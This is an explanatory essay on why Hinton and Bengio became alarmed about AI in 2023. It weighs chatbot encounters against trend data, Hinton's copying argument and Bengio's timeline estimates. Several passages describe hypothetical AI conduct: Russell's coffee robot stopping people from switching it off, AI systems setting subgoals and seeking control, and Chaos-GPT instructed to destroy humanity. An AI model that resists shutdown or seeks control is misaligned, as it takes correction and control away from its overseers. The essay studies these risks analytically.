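# Why deep learning pioneers became worried about AI in 2023, and what using chatbots told them

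## The researchers, the systems and the question

In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of deep learning, the method behind today's artificial intelligence, said publicly that they had come to fear the technology they had helped build. Each named, among his reasons, something he had seen a language model do. Hinton cited a Google model that could explain why a joke was funny, while Bengio cited ChatGPT and GPT-4, which followed a few months later. Researchers had by then been publishing measurements of AI progress for years, and both men could interpret them as well as anyone, so it is not obvious what they could have learned from using a chatbot.

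### Hinton, Bengio and LeCun

The Association for Computing Machinery gave Hinton, Bengio and Yann LeCun its 2018 Turing Award, which people in the field often liken to a Nobel Prize. The citation, printed in ACM SIGAI's *AI Researchers Win Turing Award* (2019), credits them with "conceptual and engineering breakthroughs" that made deep neural networks a critical part of computing. At the time, Hinton worked at the University of Toronto and Google. Bengio was a professor at the University of Montreal and ran Mila, the AI institute there. LeCun worked at New York University and was chief AI scientist at Facebook, now Meta.

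Their careers had crossed long before the prize. LeCun did his postdoctoral research under Hinton and worked with Bengio at Bell Labs in the early 1990s, according to GeekWire, and all three belonged to the same Canadian research programme on learning in machines and brains. So when they disagreed about the danger of AI in 2023, it was hard to attribute the disagreement to one of them not understanding how the systems work.

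Neither Hinton nor Bengio has since withdrawn the warning. In November 2026, Burne reported in *‘Godfather of AI’ warns humanity could be ‘toast’* (2026) that Hinton, by then a Nobel laureate, was still urging caution about AI that people cannot control. Ten days later, Bengio gave a similar warning in CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says* (2026).

### How a language model becomes a chatbot

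A neural network is a program made of simple processing units, which researchers call neurons because brain cells loosely inspired them. The units sit in layers and pass numbers to one another. Each connection has a strength, called its weight, which is set by training rather than by hand. As the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains, a training algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the network makes a mistake, and over many examples the layers learn to pick out useful patterns. In an image network, the early layers may detect edges and the later ones faces. The "deep" in "deep learning" refers to the number of layers.

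A large language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text. Many tasks can be written as text to continue. If a text contains several English sentences, each with its French translation, and ends with an untranslated one, the natural continuation is the missing French. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, tested OpenAI's GPT-3 this way. They typically included between 10 and 100 worked examples in the text, sometimes only one or none, without changing the model's weights. GPT-3 could answer questions, unscramble words and do three-digit arithmetic, but it struggled with some tests of reading and inference.

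A model like this continues text, which is not quite the same as answering a user. OpenAI (2022) made ChatGPT by further training a language model from its GPT-3.5 series. Human trainers first wrote conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and the model learned to imitate these conversations. Trainers then ranked alternative replies from best to worst. OpenAI used the rankings to build a second model that scores replies, and trained the chatbot to produce replies that scored well. It repeated this process several times.

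OpenAI said in its announcement of ChatGPT that the underlying GPT-3.5 model had finished training in early 2022. The ChatGPT released that November was this existing model with conversational training and a free web page. OpenAI also warned that ChatGPT might fail on a question in one wording and answer it correctly in another. One person's conversation is therefore a small sample of what the system can do, and their choice of words can make it seem more or less capable than it is.

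### What happened between 2020 and 2023

- May 2020: OpenAI researchers published their paper on GPT-3. It had 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers (mostly weights) that training sets, ten times as many as any earlier model of its kind. Brown and colleagues also trained seven smaller versions and found that on most tasks performance rose fairly smoothly with size.
- April 2022: Google announced PaLM, with 540 billion parameters. Narang and Chowdhery (2022), in *Pathways Language Model (PaLM)*, reported that it solved 58% of a set of school mathematics problems, close to the 60% that children aged nine to twelve average. They added that it could explain new jokes that appeared nowhere on the web, and printed an example about a whale.
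- November 2022: OpenAI released ChatGPT.
- March 2023: OpenAI released GPT-4. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit organisation, published an open letter asking for a pause in the training of anything more powerful.
- May 2023: On the first of the month the press reported that Hinton had left Google. On the 30th the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, released a one-sentence statement about the risk of human extinction.
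- August 2023: Bengio published an essay on his change of mind, *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*.

The March letter and the May statement asked for different things. The March letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), called on every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It asked for the pause to be public and verifiable, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. It did not ask for a halt to AI research in general. The letter is dated 22 March and reached the news a week later, when Kahn (2023) described its early supporters in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*. The Institute's count of signatories eventually passed 31,000.

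Bengio signed the open letter on 29 March, according to Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*. LeCun did not sign it, writing on Twitter, "I disagree with its premise." He later deleted the post, but it is quoted in IoT World Today's *Musk, Wozniak Support Pausing the Training of ‘Powerful’ AI*. In April he and Andrew Ng, another prominent AI researcher, argued against the proposed pause in an online discussion that drew thousands of viewers, VentureBeat reported.

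Hinton did not sign the pause letter either, but we can infer little from that about what he believed in March. He still worked for Google, and he told the New York Times, in *“The Godfather of A.I.” Leaves Google and Warns of Danger Ahead* (2023), that he had not wanted to criticise Google or other companies publicly until he had quit. For the same reason, he did not sign a second letter, in which 19 current and former leaders of an academic AI society warned of the technology's risks. He gave notice in April. By 1 May, Fortune (2023) was reporting that he regretted his life's work because of the ways people could misuse it.

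The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* (2023), released in May, begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and lists that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It contains no demand that anyone stop anything. According to The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction Industry Leaders Warn* (2023), more than 350 people initially signed it, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Hinton and Bengio are the first two names on the Center's list, which does not include LeCun.

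### Three beliefs that an encounter might change

Someone who tries a chatbot and comes away alarmed may have changed their mind about capability, timeline or danger. Capability is what today's systems can do. A timeline is an estimate of when AI will reach a stated level, usually human level. People disagree about what human level means, so those who give different dates may be predicting different events. Danger is the chance that advanced AI causes a catastrophe, which could happen through misuse, where people use AI to cause destruction, or through loss of control, where AI systems operate outside anyone's control and nobody has a clear way to regain it.

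Capability is the only thing a user can observe in a conversation, and only in part. Suppose a model explains a joke and cannot have copied the explanation. To infer a timeline for human-level AI from this, an observer must also believe that explaining jokes draws on abilities human-level intelligence needs, that the methods used to build the model will keep working as developers spend more on them, and that no missing ingredient will delay developers for decades. A researcher who expects such a missing ingredient can agree that the explanation was excellent without changing their estimate of when human-level AI will arrive.

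The danger from human-level AI depends on more than when it arrives. It also depends on whether developers will know how to control such a system by the time they have one, whether somebody will use it for harm even if they do, and whether companies or governments will prevent that misuse. Nobody can answer these questions by chatting with an AI system. Timelines still matter to people who worry about AI risk because an earlier date leaves less time to prepare.

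Suppose a researcher thinks human-level AI has a 10% chance of arriving within twenty years and, if it does, a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance of a catastrophe by that route is then 1%. If the researcher tries a chatbot and raises the chance of arrival to 50%, the chance of catastrophe rises to 5%, even though the researcher has learned nothing about whether people can control such a system. Perhaps the chance that human-level AI causes a catastrophe if it arrives should rise as well, because safety research will have had less time. But that depends on how much time safety research needs, and a chatbot session provides no evidence about that.

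The argument about misuse has fewer steps because it does not need a timeline for human-level AI. A system that writes convincing text is useful to a propagandist now, whether human-level AI is five years away or a hundred. Bengio made a similar argument in *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test* (2023), when he defended signing the pause letter. He wrote that it would be technically wrong to call GPT-4 a system that would become autonomous and threaten humanity, and that the letter made no such claim. He said the likely danger came from people using these tools and their successors over the next few years, either with bad intentions or without seeing the consequences. Signing the letter therefore did not commit anyone to a belief about loss of control or a date for human-level AI.

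### Three possible answers

Researchers can learn about AI through first-hand encounters or trend data. In a first-hand encounter, a researcher uses a system instead of reading about its results. Trend data are published measurements of how AI performance changes with time, computing power, model size or training data. The GPT-3 paper provided trend data by reporting results for eight models of different sizes. Scaling laws are formulas that researchers fit to such measurements to predict a model's error. PaLM's jokes fit neatly into neither category. Google published an example in April 2022, before ChatGPT, so the public could read it, but it was a chosen example that didn't show how performance changed, and so it was missing from the trend data.

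One possibility is that using the systems gave the researchers information that was missing from the trend data. A benchmark, a standard test for AI models, yields a score on questions somebody else picked, whereas a user can ask about whatever they most doubt the machine can do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* offers some general support for the idea that test scores and practical use can give different impressions. It describes an "evaluation gap" between how systems perform in tests before release and how useful or risky they turn out to be. But that gap mostly runs in the wrong direction to explain Hinton and Bengio's reaction. Test results often seem to overstate how useful a system is in practice, and both men were more impressed after using the systems than before.

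Another possibility is that using the chatbots made information the researchers already had more vivid, meaning more concrete, close and emotionally striking, whatever its value as evidence. Time described Bengio's reaction to ChatGPT as "visceral" and reported that he took all winter and much of the spring to adjust, intellectually and emotionally. If he already had the relevant facts, a perfectly consistent reasoner in his place would have changed his view earlier, and using ChatGPT only ended the delay. That could still have improved his judgment if he had been giving those facts too little weight.

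Alternatively, using chatbots may have misled the researchers. Until recently, only people wrote fluent paragraphs, so it was reasonable to take fluency as a sign of understanding. That habit could lead someone to overrate a language model. In 2020, Brown and colleagues found that human judges had difficulty telling GPT-3's news articles from articles written by people. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT, it cautioned that the system sometimes gave answers that sounded plausible but were wrong or made no sense.

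More than one of these answers can be true, since they may apply to different beliefs or different people. Using ChatGPT might have taught Bengio something new about what AI could do, while his view of its danger rested on an argument he had read years before. The same kind of experience might have informed one man and misled another. Finding out whether AI is as dangerous as Hinton and Bengio now think would not settle the question, because people sometimes reach true beliefs from poor evidence.

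## Geoffrey Hinton's account: jokes, stored knowledge and digital copying

Hinton gave one of his fullest explanations in PBS's *Geoffrey Hinton Warns of the “Existential Threat” of AI* (2023), a television interview about a week after the news that he had left Google. Asked whether there had been a tipping point, he said there had been "several ingredients". "A year or two ago" he had used Google's PaLM and found that it could explain why jokes were funny. This was his litmus test for whether such systems really understood anything, and the result left him "slightly shocked". He had also noticed that chatbots held thousands of times more knowledge than any person, with about a hundredth as many connections as a brain. Then, "a couple months ago", he had become convinced that digital systems learn better than brains do, in particular because identical copies of a network can pool what each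 has learned.

Only the joke test clearly comes from Hinton's own use of a chatbot. The storage comparison combines a count of a chatbot's connections with an impression that anyone could get from using one. Someone who knew a little about how engineers train digital networks could make the copying argument without ever using a chatbot.

### The storage comparison

A neural network keeps what it has learned in the weights of its connections. Hinton said a brain has about 100 trillion connections and a chatbot about one trillion. He told PBS that systems like ChatGPT have thousands of times more common-sense knowledge than a person. In a conference talk that same month, he said a thousand times, according to Brown's *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*. Even on the lower figure, a chatbot holds 1,000 times the knowledge in a hundredth of the connections, or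 about 100,000 times as much per connection. Hinton concluded that chatbots probably have a better way of getting information into their connections.

The connection counts are rough but reasonable. The factor of a thousand is a guess, because nobody has a unit for common-sense knowledge. A chatbot knows far more than a person if we count facts that can be looked up, such as drug names or the plots of novels, but this is much less obvious if we count knowing how to carry a full cup upstairs. People also use many of their connections for seeing, walking and keeping their balance, which ChatGPT did not have to do.

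People may know less per connection than chatbots simply because they have read less. Hinton himself said in MIT Technology Review's *AI pioneer Geoff Hinton* (2020) that people have a huge number of parameters compared with the amount of data they get. Knowing less per connection therefore doesn't show that the brain is bad at storing knowledge.

In that 2020 interview, he used almost the same numbers to argue that the field needed a "massive increase in scale", along with quite a few conceptual breakthroughs. He called GPT-3, with its 175 billion parameters, a thousand times smaller than the brain (about 570 times is closer). By 2023, he saw the models' small size as evidence of how few parameters they needed.

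Hinton's reversal is defensible. A researcher who expects such a small network to be limited, then finds that it can answer questions on nearly any subject, should conclude that matching the brain's size matters less than he thought. But Hinton changed his view because of how much the models could do, and published test results showed much of that too.

### Copying and mortal computation

Suppose 10,000 computers each run a copy of the same network, with identical weights. Each copy processes different text and calculates how to change every weight so as to predict that text better. The computers then average the proposed changes and apply the average everywhere. If copy number i proposes the change Δᵢ and there are N copies, then every copy's weights go from w to

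w + (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_N) / N

Now the copies are identical again, and each has learned something from all 10,000 texts although it processed only one.

This works only if the copies match exactly, so that each weight does the same job in every copy. Brains don't match, so one person's connection strengths would be useless in another person's head, and people have to teach each other with sentences instead. Hinton told PBS that speech carries hundreds of bits a second, while digital copies can exchange trillions. At 100 bits a second, someone talking without a break would need about 317 years to pass on one trillion bits.

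Hinton used a medical example to show how this might help (Lazarus, 2023, *The godfather of AI*). A patient with a rare condition is lucky to find a doctor who has seen even one case before, but a doctor who had seen 100 million patients would have seen dozens.

However, comparing bits exaggerates the advantage, because a trillion bits of changes to weights contain less than a trillion bits of knowledge. Many of the changes are tiny or repeat one another. Sentences are a slow way to share knowledge, but a well-chosen one can convey something important in few bits. For example, the warning "Don't eat the mushrooms by the gate" takes fewer than 300.

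Hinton also told Lazarus that when one digital agent learns something, the others know it instantly. This describes copies of a model in training. People chatting with ChatGPT in 2023 were not changing the weights of anyone else's chatbot as they typed. Even so, a group of copies can learn from far more data than any person could get through in a lifetime, which is most of what Hinton's argument requires.

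Hinton seems to have begun changing his mind when he tried to build a more brain-like AI that would use less electricity, according to *Rage Against the Machine*, a Toronto Life profile from late 2023. Digital hardware has to behave identically from one machine to the next. Hinton's alternative was analog hardware, where machines could differ and each would learn to use its own quirks.

He presented the idea in December 2022 at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, together with a training method he called Forward-Forward. According to a press report of the talk, quoted by New Savanna (2022), he promised computing that would use very little power and hardware that could be "grown" without expensive chip factories. He called the idea mortal computation because the knowledge is inseparable from the hardware.

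*Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence* (Hinton, 2023), the abstract of a talk Hinton gave that autumn, describes the drawback of mortal computers. When a mortal computer dies, its knowledge is lost. A younger machine can preserve some of that knowledge only by learning to mimic the older one's outputs, which is slow, as education is. Two such machines cannot average their weights, because their weights do different jobs. A brain is a mortal computer in this sense, so the property that lets it run on so little power also stops people from copying what they know. Between December and the spring, Hinton's attention moved from the low power use to this drawback.

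Toronto Life adds that Hinton's AI got worse as it became more like a brain. This disappointing result in his own research would be a further kind of evidence, separate from encounters with chatbots and trend data. It is hard to know how much weight to give it, because brains learn well on very little power, by a method nobody has fully worked out, and Hinton may have been using the wrong one.

### Learning from less data

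The obvious objection is that a child learns to talk from a tiny fraction of the words used to train a chatbot, which seems to show that the brain has the better learning algorithm. Hinton made a similar point in 2020, when he said that neural networks were surprisingly good at learning from small amounts of data "but people are even better".

By May 2023 Hinton had replied that GPT-4, once trained, learns new things quickly (Fortune, 2023). An adult brings decades of learning to every new task, so on this view we should compare adults with trained models rather than untrained networks. A trained model such as GPT-3 can pick up a task from a few examples.

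The reply deals with one version of the objection, but it does not explain why the model needed so much text to reach that point when a child does not.

Learning in conversation also fits badly with the copying argument, because it doesn't change the model's weights. Copies of the model therefore have no weight changes to average, and each loses what it learned when the conversation ends. The chatbots of 2023 could learn quickly in conversation and could share what they learned in training, but these were separate processes.

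Hinton could accept that brains learn more from each example and still be worried, because digital copies can learn from so many more examples. This is a weaker claim than he made to PBS, where he said the brain's learning algorithm was not as good, but it is easier to defend.

### When he changed his mind

Google announced PaLM in April 2022, so Hinton probably tried his jokes on it around then, or a little earlier if he had access as an employee. If the jokes alone had changed his mind, we would expect his statements during the rest of that year to show it. In June 2022 he was a guest on The Robot Brains Podcast, whose notes list "why it's better to grow our computers than manufacture them" among the topics. In December, about eight months after the PaLM announcement, he was still publicly promoting computers that work more like brains, recommending mortal computation at NeurIPS.

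The best evidence about the order of events is an interview Hinton recorded in January 2023, before his views changed, so he could not have shaped it to fit a later story. In On the Media's *Geoffrey Hinton on How Neural Networks Revolutionized AI*, he explained that 10,000 copies of a network can run on 10,000 computers and share what they learn by sharing their weights, whereas people are limited to language. When the presenter remarked that computers are telepathic, he agreed that it was as if they were. He was making nearly the whole copying argument four months before he gave it on PBS as a reason for alarm.

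Hinton did not sound alarmed in January. The presenter asked which uses of AI concerned him, and he named autonomous weapons. When she asked how the technology might ultimately affect the way people live, he said that was more than five years off and he had no idea.

Hinton wasn't especially impressed by ChatGPT. He said its abilities were "not significantly different" from those of several existing systems, and that it had made a big impact because its engineers had made it easy to use. As an example of its understanding, he described a piece it had written about losing a sock in the dryer, in the style of the Declaration of Independence. ChatGPT wrote that socks are endowed with inalienable rights "by their manufacturer", which Hinton thought showed it understood that a manufacturer is to a sock what God is to a person. He added that Google's big models could probably supply better examples.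 This is consistent with his having been impressed by PaLM, although he did not mention jokes.

The change seems to have come a few weeks later. Time (2023) describes a "slow eureka moment" during February, in which Hinton realised that digital intelligence might already be better than the brain and merely smaller. This fits what he told PBS in May, when he dated the change to a "couple months ago". He often cited GPT-4 that spring, but it probably did not start the change, because OpenAI did not release it under its own name until March.

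So between January and February Hinton drew a new conclusion from facts about copying that he appears to have known already. Philosophers call such facts old evidence, meaning that a person knew them before seeing that they bear on a hypothesis.

The jokes may still have contributed to Hinton's worry. The copying argument is frightening only to someone who already believes that the system being copied is intelligent, or soon will be. Copies of a spam filter can also pool what they learn, but this doesn't worry people. In 2020 Hinton had said that GPT-3 must understand a lot, but that it was "not quite clear" how much. PaLM's jokes may have settled that question for him, whether or not they should have, and so made the copying argument matter to him later.

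If so, the encounter gave Hinton a premise, but he still needed an argument to reach his conclusion. A reader of Google's PaLM announcement could have got roughly the same premise from the example printed there, but Hinton could try his own jokes instead of relying on one Google had picked.

### How far he moved

Hinton says he used to say general intelligence was something like 50 years away. In May 2023 he told Lazarus that many people expected AI to become smarter than people in "maybe 20 years, maybe five", and Toronto Life gives five to 20 years as his own estimate. He did not think AI was smarter than people yet. He told the BBC, Fortune (2023) reported, that GPT-4 far exceeded a person in general knowledge but was worse at reasoning. On PBS he compared predicting the future to looking into fog, with a wall at about five years. It's a little odd to give a range of up to 20 years while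 saying that one can't see past five, but perhaps he meant that he could no longer rule out the early end of the range.

His view of the danger changed more. He had worried for years about autonomous weapons and fake news, but told Lazarus he had "always kind of ignored" the possibility of AI wiping out humanity. Now he thought there was a significant chance of it. When Lazarus pressed him for a number, Hinton first declined, then offered what he called a very sloppy version of Pascal: if there are two alternatives and you have very little understanding of what is going on, you should say 50%.

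That figure reflects his ignorance more than the risk. If we list three outcomes instead (AI kills everyone, AI takes over but leaves people alive, people stay in charge), the same rule puts extinction at 33%. In a later interview, after his Nobel Prize, he estimated a 20% chance of catastrophic harm within 20 years, according to Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?*. He was estimating something different, over a stated period, so this isn't a fall from 50%.

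Hinton's argument that more intelligent AI could be dangerous is mainly about control, rather than jokes or copying. Brown reports that he expects someone will eventually give AI systems the ability to set their own subgoals, which are intermediate aims that serve a larger one. Because more control helps with almost any aim, he expects the systems to seek it. If they are much more intelligent than people, people may not be able to stop them. He told Lazarus that the only case he knew of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one was a baby controlling its mother, and that evolution had wired the mother to respond.

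Hinton could have accepted all of this decades earlier, but by his own account it had not troubled him because the risks looked "a long way off". PaLM and the copying argument led him to expect such systems sooner, and the question of control then became urgent.

### Leaving Google

Hinton's employment at Google affects how far we can trust this chronology. He gave Lazarus three reasons for leaving. At 75 he was finding technical work harder, he wanted to praise Google's record and be believed, and he was aware of "self-censorship", which he thought inevitable for anyone who works for an organisation. On PBS he said it wasn't honest to take a company's money and then ignore its interests. He also rejected the story that he had left because Google was doing bad things, calling it more or less the opposite of the truth.

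If Hinton was censoring himself, his calm in 2022 and January 2023 might only have been discretion. His complaint about autonomous weapons is weak evidence against this, because he directed it at governments. His March 2023 interview with CBS is stronger evidence, because he voiced the most alarming part of his view on television while still working at Google. When the reporter asked about the chances of AI wiping out humanity, he said "it's not inconceivable", according to an AFP story in The Jordan Times. When PBS asked what he could say now that he couldn't have said a few months before, he answered, "Not much, really."

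Hinton may already have decided to leave Google by the time of the CBS interview. Popular Science's *‘Godfather of AI’ quits Google to talk openly about the dangers* says he told Google of his decision in March, although the New York Times, whose interview it cites, says he gave notice in April. He had less reason to hold back if he was leaving, so the interview is an imperfect guide to what he would have said in January. Still, it seems more likely that he was not yet very worried in January than that he was hiding his worry, especially since he says so himself.

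PBS also asked Hinton why he had not signed the pause letter. He called its demand "completely unrealistic", because AI would be too useful in medicine and elsewhere for anyone to stop it. He wanted spending on control and side effects to equal spending on development, and estimated that development was then getting about 99% of the total. He therefore had reasons besides loyalty to Google for not signing.

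Hinton was probably sincere about the danger, though he could still be wrong about what changed his mind. Some people treat his resignation as proof that the danger is real, or at least that he believes in it. But he gave up less by resigning than a younger researcher would have, since he was near the end of his technical career and had sold his company to Google for $44 million a decade earlier. Better evidence of his sincerity is that he had little to gain by inventing a fear that made his life's work look like a mistake. Toronto Life reports that his media handler at Google warned him that the alarm might overshadow everything else he had achieved.

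### Later retellings

Hinton has now told this story for more than three years, and it has changed along the way.

| Interview | Jokes | Storage comparison | Copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lazarus, May 2023 | Yes (PaLM) | No | Yes |
| PBS, May 2023 | Yes (PaLM) | Yes | Yes |
| Toronto Life, late 2023 | Yes (ChatGPT) | No | Yes |
| Longview Investigations, 2025 | No | No | Yes |
| CEOInterviews, June 2026 | Yes (Google chatbots) | No | Yes |

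Lazarus's article gives the most condensed version. PaLM explains a joke, Hinton is shocked, and he concludes that this might be a much better form of intelligence that will replace people. That conclusion doesn't follow from the joke alone, because people can explain jokes too. The copying argument, which comes later in the same article, might supply the missing reason. Information Age still used the joke rather than copying in its headline, *Geoffrey Hinton realised mankind was history when AI got the joke*.

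In *The Last Invention*, a 2025 podcast from Longview Investigations, Hinton dates his worry to "early 2023" and no longer mentions jokes. He attributes the worry to copying and to what he calls immortality, meaning that if someone stores a network's weights, they can destroy all the hardware and bring the same network back later. He also describes a wider gap between people and machines, putting human communication at a few bits a second, down from the hundreds he had told PBS.

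In 2023, Hinton cited the baby and its mother as the only exception to a worrying rule. In that 2025 podcast, he proposed using their relationship as a model, with developers trying to give a superintelligent AI something like maternal instincts so that it would not want to stop caring about people.

Hinton mentioned the jokes again in June 2026, on the Big Technology podcast. CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on AI understanding* quotes him from the recording as saying that "a combination of two things" had made him realise how dangerous AI was. The first was the jokes, which he credited to Google chatbots that predated OpenAI's. To understand why a joke is funny, he said, "you have to understand quite a lot." The second was copying, which he describes in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on AI architecture* much as he had in 2023: each copy proposes changes to its weights, and all the copies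 adopt the average. He did not include the storage comparison.

In 2023 he told PBS that bringing sentience into the discussion "just clouds the issue". In Big Technology's 2026 interview, *Nobel Prize Winner Geoffrey Hinton on AI*, he goes further and says he believes AI models are already conscious, a view that the host notes still makes him an outlier in his field. This can't have been among his publicly stated reasons in 2023, so it doesn't belong in an account of what alarmed him then.

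Digital copying is the only element in every version of Hinton's account, which fits the evidence that it finally changed his mind. But he presents it as a sudden realisation and does not mention that he had calmly explained the same thing to On the Media a few weeks earlier.

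## Yoshua Bengio's account: ChatGPT, GPT-4 and an argument he already knew

In 2019, four years before he started to worry about AI, Bengio reviewed a draft of *Human Compatible*, a book by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Russell argues that a very capable machine is dangerous if the goal people give it leaves out something they care about, because it will pursue the goal anyway. It may also resist correction. A robot sent to fetch coffee has a reason to stop people from switching it off, since it can't fetch the coffee if it is off.

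In his August 2023 essay, Bengio wrote that he had understood Russell's argument intellectually without digesting what it meant for him or his career. He had thought human-level AI was decades to centuries away, so people would benefit greatly from AI before it became dangerous. He had also assumed it would work quite differently from the systems of 2019, which made safety measures hard to design. The networks in his own lab were so incompetent compared with people that he found it hard to feel threatened.

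Nearly all of Bengio's reasons for calm depended on human-level AI being far off. If it is close, the benefits may not come long before the danger, and the AI will probably resemble what researchers already have. A shorter timeline could therefore remove most of those reasons, even if he learned nothing new about controlling AI. He gave much the same account in an autumn 2023 interview, Obsolete's *Yoshua Bengio on Why AI Labs are “Playing Dice with Humanity’s Future”*. Russell's book had shown him that making AI safe was not so easy, he said, and when his timeline shortened, it was like "one plus one equals two".

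### From ChatGPT to GPT-4

When OpenAI released ChatGPT, Bengio immediately looked for its failures. He found unusual cases where it wrote incoherently, and took them as a sign that it was still far from what he calls system 2 abilities. Psychologists use "system 1" for quick intuition and "system 2" for the slow, deliberate reasoning that most people need to multiply 17 by 24.

Within a month or two, Bengio was increasingly impressed. ChatGPT still made things up and contradicted itself, but he thought it had largely mastered language and could usually produce at least the appearance of reasoning. When GPT-4 came out in March, he thought the progress on system 2 abilities was obvious.

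These were new observations, and they are more credible because Bengio began by trying to make ChatGPT fail. But he doesn't list his questions in his essay or say whether he put the same ones to both ChatGPT and GPT-4. Since ChatGPT was sensitive to wording, some of the improvement may have come from Bengio learning how to word his questions.

Bengio inferred that reasoning might not need the new ingredient he had been looking for. That inference and his own research led him to conclude that human-level AI was much closer than he had thought.

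According to the essay, Bengio started reading more about AI safety only after this. He reached a conclusion he called critically important, that nobody yet knows how to make an AI agent controllable. If he has the order right, safety researchers did not persuade him that the timeline was short. Much of what he read was a fuller version of an argument he had met in 2019, which now felt urgent.

### The missing ingredient

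Bengio had argued in his own papers that neural networks lacked something they needed for deliberate reasoning, and he had spent almost a decade trying to supply it. His 2023 *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* lists the abilities he had in mind: reasoning, a world model, causality, and estimating one's own uncertainty. A world model is an internal picture of how things work, which lets a system predict what would happen in a situation it has never encountered. A system that understands causality can tell that umbrellas don't cause rain, even though the two appear together, so it can predict that banning umbrellas won't stop the rain. A system that can estimate its own uncertainty can say when it doesn't know the answer, which ChatGPT was noticeably bad at.

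If an ingredient is missing, a bigger network should become more fluent and knowledgeable but still reason badly until somebody changes the design. GPT-4 looked like a counterexample because it reasoned better than ChatGPT, even though Bengio thought OpenAI had probably changed nothing fundamental and had only used more computing power, trained for longer, or found more or better data.

This inference is reasonable but has some weak points. OpenAI disclosed few details of GPT-4, so Bengio was making an informed guess about its design. GPT-4 may also have improved in a way that would never close the gap. A student who memorises more worked examples will pass more exams, but may be no better at a problem unlike any of them. Bengio was also comparing only two systems, released four months apart. Whether GPT-4 was better than published trends implied is a separate question.

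Still, someone who had expected reasoning to stay poor should have become less sure that an ingredient was missing. Bengio went no further. In the FAQ he still agreed that AI lacked "fundamental pieces", but he said his concern did not depend on scale being enough. He thought larger networks with minor changes to their algorithms might close the gap. If not, researchers with billions of dollars behind them were looking for the missing pieces and might find them within a few years.

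Bengio was one of those researchers, and by August 2023 he had been working for over two years on a new way to train large networks that he thought might bridge the system 2 gap. The FAQ outlines an approach of this kind, which would keep the existing large networks but train them to reason better, be more coherent, and imagine plans and alternatives to what actually happened. A method like this would need to add less if scaling had already closed more of the gap.

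So part of Bengio's evidence came from his own research rather than from chatbots or trend data. Outsiders should probably discount it somewhat, because researchers tend to think well of their own projects. The FAQ includes a good version of this objection, that researchers often think they are about to reach the top of the mountain, only to find another mountain behind it. Bengio answered "Very true", and said it was wiser to be prudent because nobody could tell whether there was another mountain.

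That is a good reason to take precautions, but it fits badly with the estimate in his essay, which puts human-level AI 5 to 20 years away with 90% confidence. If he divided the remaining 10% evenly, he saw only a 5% chance that it would take longer than 20 years. For that to be right, a hidden obstacle would have to be unlikely or quick to overcome.

The change was also very large. The FAQ gives his previous range as 20 to 100 years, which overlaps the new range of 5 to 20 years only at 20. If he had held the old range with the same confidence, he would have given human-level AI about a 5% chance of arriving within 20 years, and a few months later he gave it about 95%. He may not have meant the percentages so literally, since the FAQ gives the same range and confidence for superhuman AI, which ought to be harder to build. His reasoning from human-level to superhuman AI relied on Hinton's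 argument about digital copies sharing what they learn.

### From a date to a danger

The FAQ also divides the risk of catastrophe into four statements, and Bengio invites readers to put a probability on each.

- A: within ten years, people will know how to build a superhuman AI at a cost that a midsize company can afford.
- B: if A is true, someone will deliberately tell such an AI to do something catastrophic.
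- C: if A is true, someone will instruct it in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned, for example by giving it a strong goal of preserving itself.
- D: even if A happens, followed by B or C, existing defences will protect us.

The risk is then approximately

P(A) × [1 − (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C))] × (1 − P(D))

The square brackets contain the chance that B or C happens, assuming they are independent. Suppose A and C each have a probability of 50% and D has a probability of 80%. Raising B from 10% to 90% increases the risk only from 5.5% to 9.5%, because C could cause a catastrophe without B. Lowering D from 80% to 60% doubles the risk, whatever the other numbers are.

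Bengio learned mainly about A from using ChatGPT and GPT-4. For B and C, he could point to what other people had done with language models that spring. Auto-GPT, a program that lets a language model pursue goals on the internet, showed how easily someone could turn a chatbot into an agent. Then someone made Chaos-GPT and told it to destroy humanity. It was a joke, and the AI was nowhere near competent enough to do it, but after that it was harder to argue that nobody would give an AI such an instruction. Anyone who followed the news could have learned this as easily as Bengio did.

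Bengio had less evidence for D. He argued that society built its defences against people, and that it isn't clear how well they would work against something more intelligent.

### Was ChatGPT passing the Turing test?

Bengio wrote in his essay that, during his early use of ChatGPT, he had begun to realise that top AI systems were "essentially passing the Turing test, at some statistical threshold", which he had not expected at all. In the test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and then has to say which is the person. Other people have since tested Bengio's claim.

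Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen have run the best series of experiments on whether people can tell chatbots from humans. In *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023), they used a simpler version of the test on a public website. Each judge talked to a single partner for up to five minutes and decided whether it was human. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024), they repeated this with 500 participants, randomly assigned to roles.

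In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) had each judge talk to a person and a machine at the same time, as Turing had proposed. They ran 1,023 five-minute games with students and online participants, followed by 396 fifteen-minute games. Every experiment included ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that follows simple rules, to check that the judges were paying attention.

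| Experiment | Judge talks to | Language models judged human | ELIZA judged human | People judged human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | One partner, up to 5 minutes | GPT-3.5: 5–20%; GPT-4: 6–50% | 22% | 66% |
| 2024 | One partner, 5 minutes | GPT-3.5: 50%; GPT-4: 54% | 22% | 67% |
| 2026 | Person and machine, 5 minutes | GPT-4.5: 73% | 23% | 27% against GPT-4.5 |
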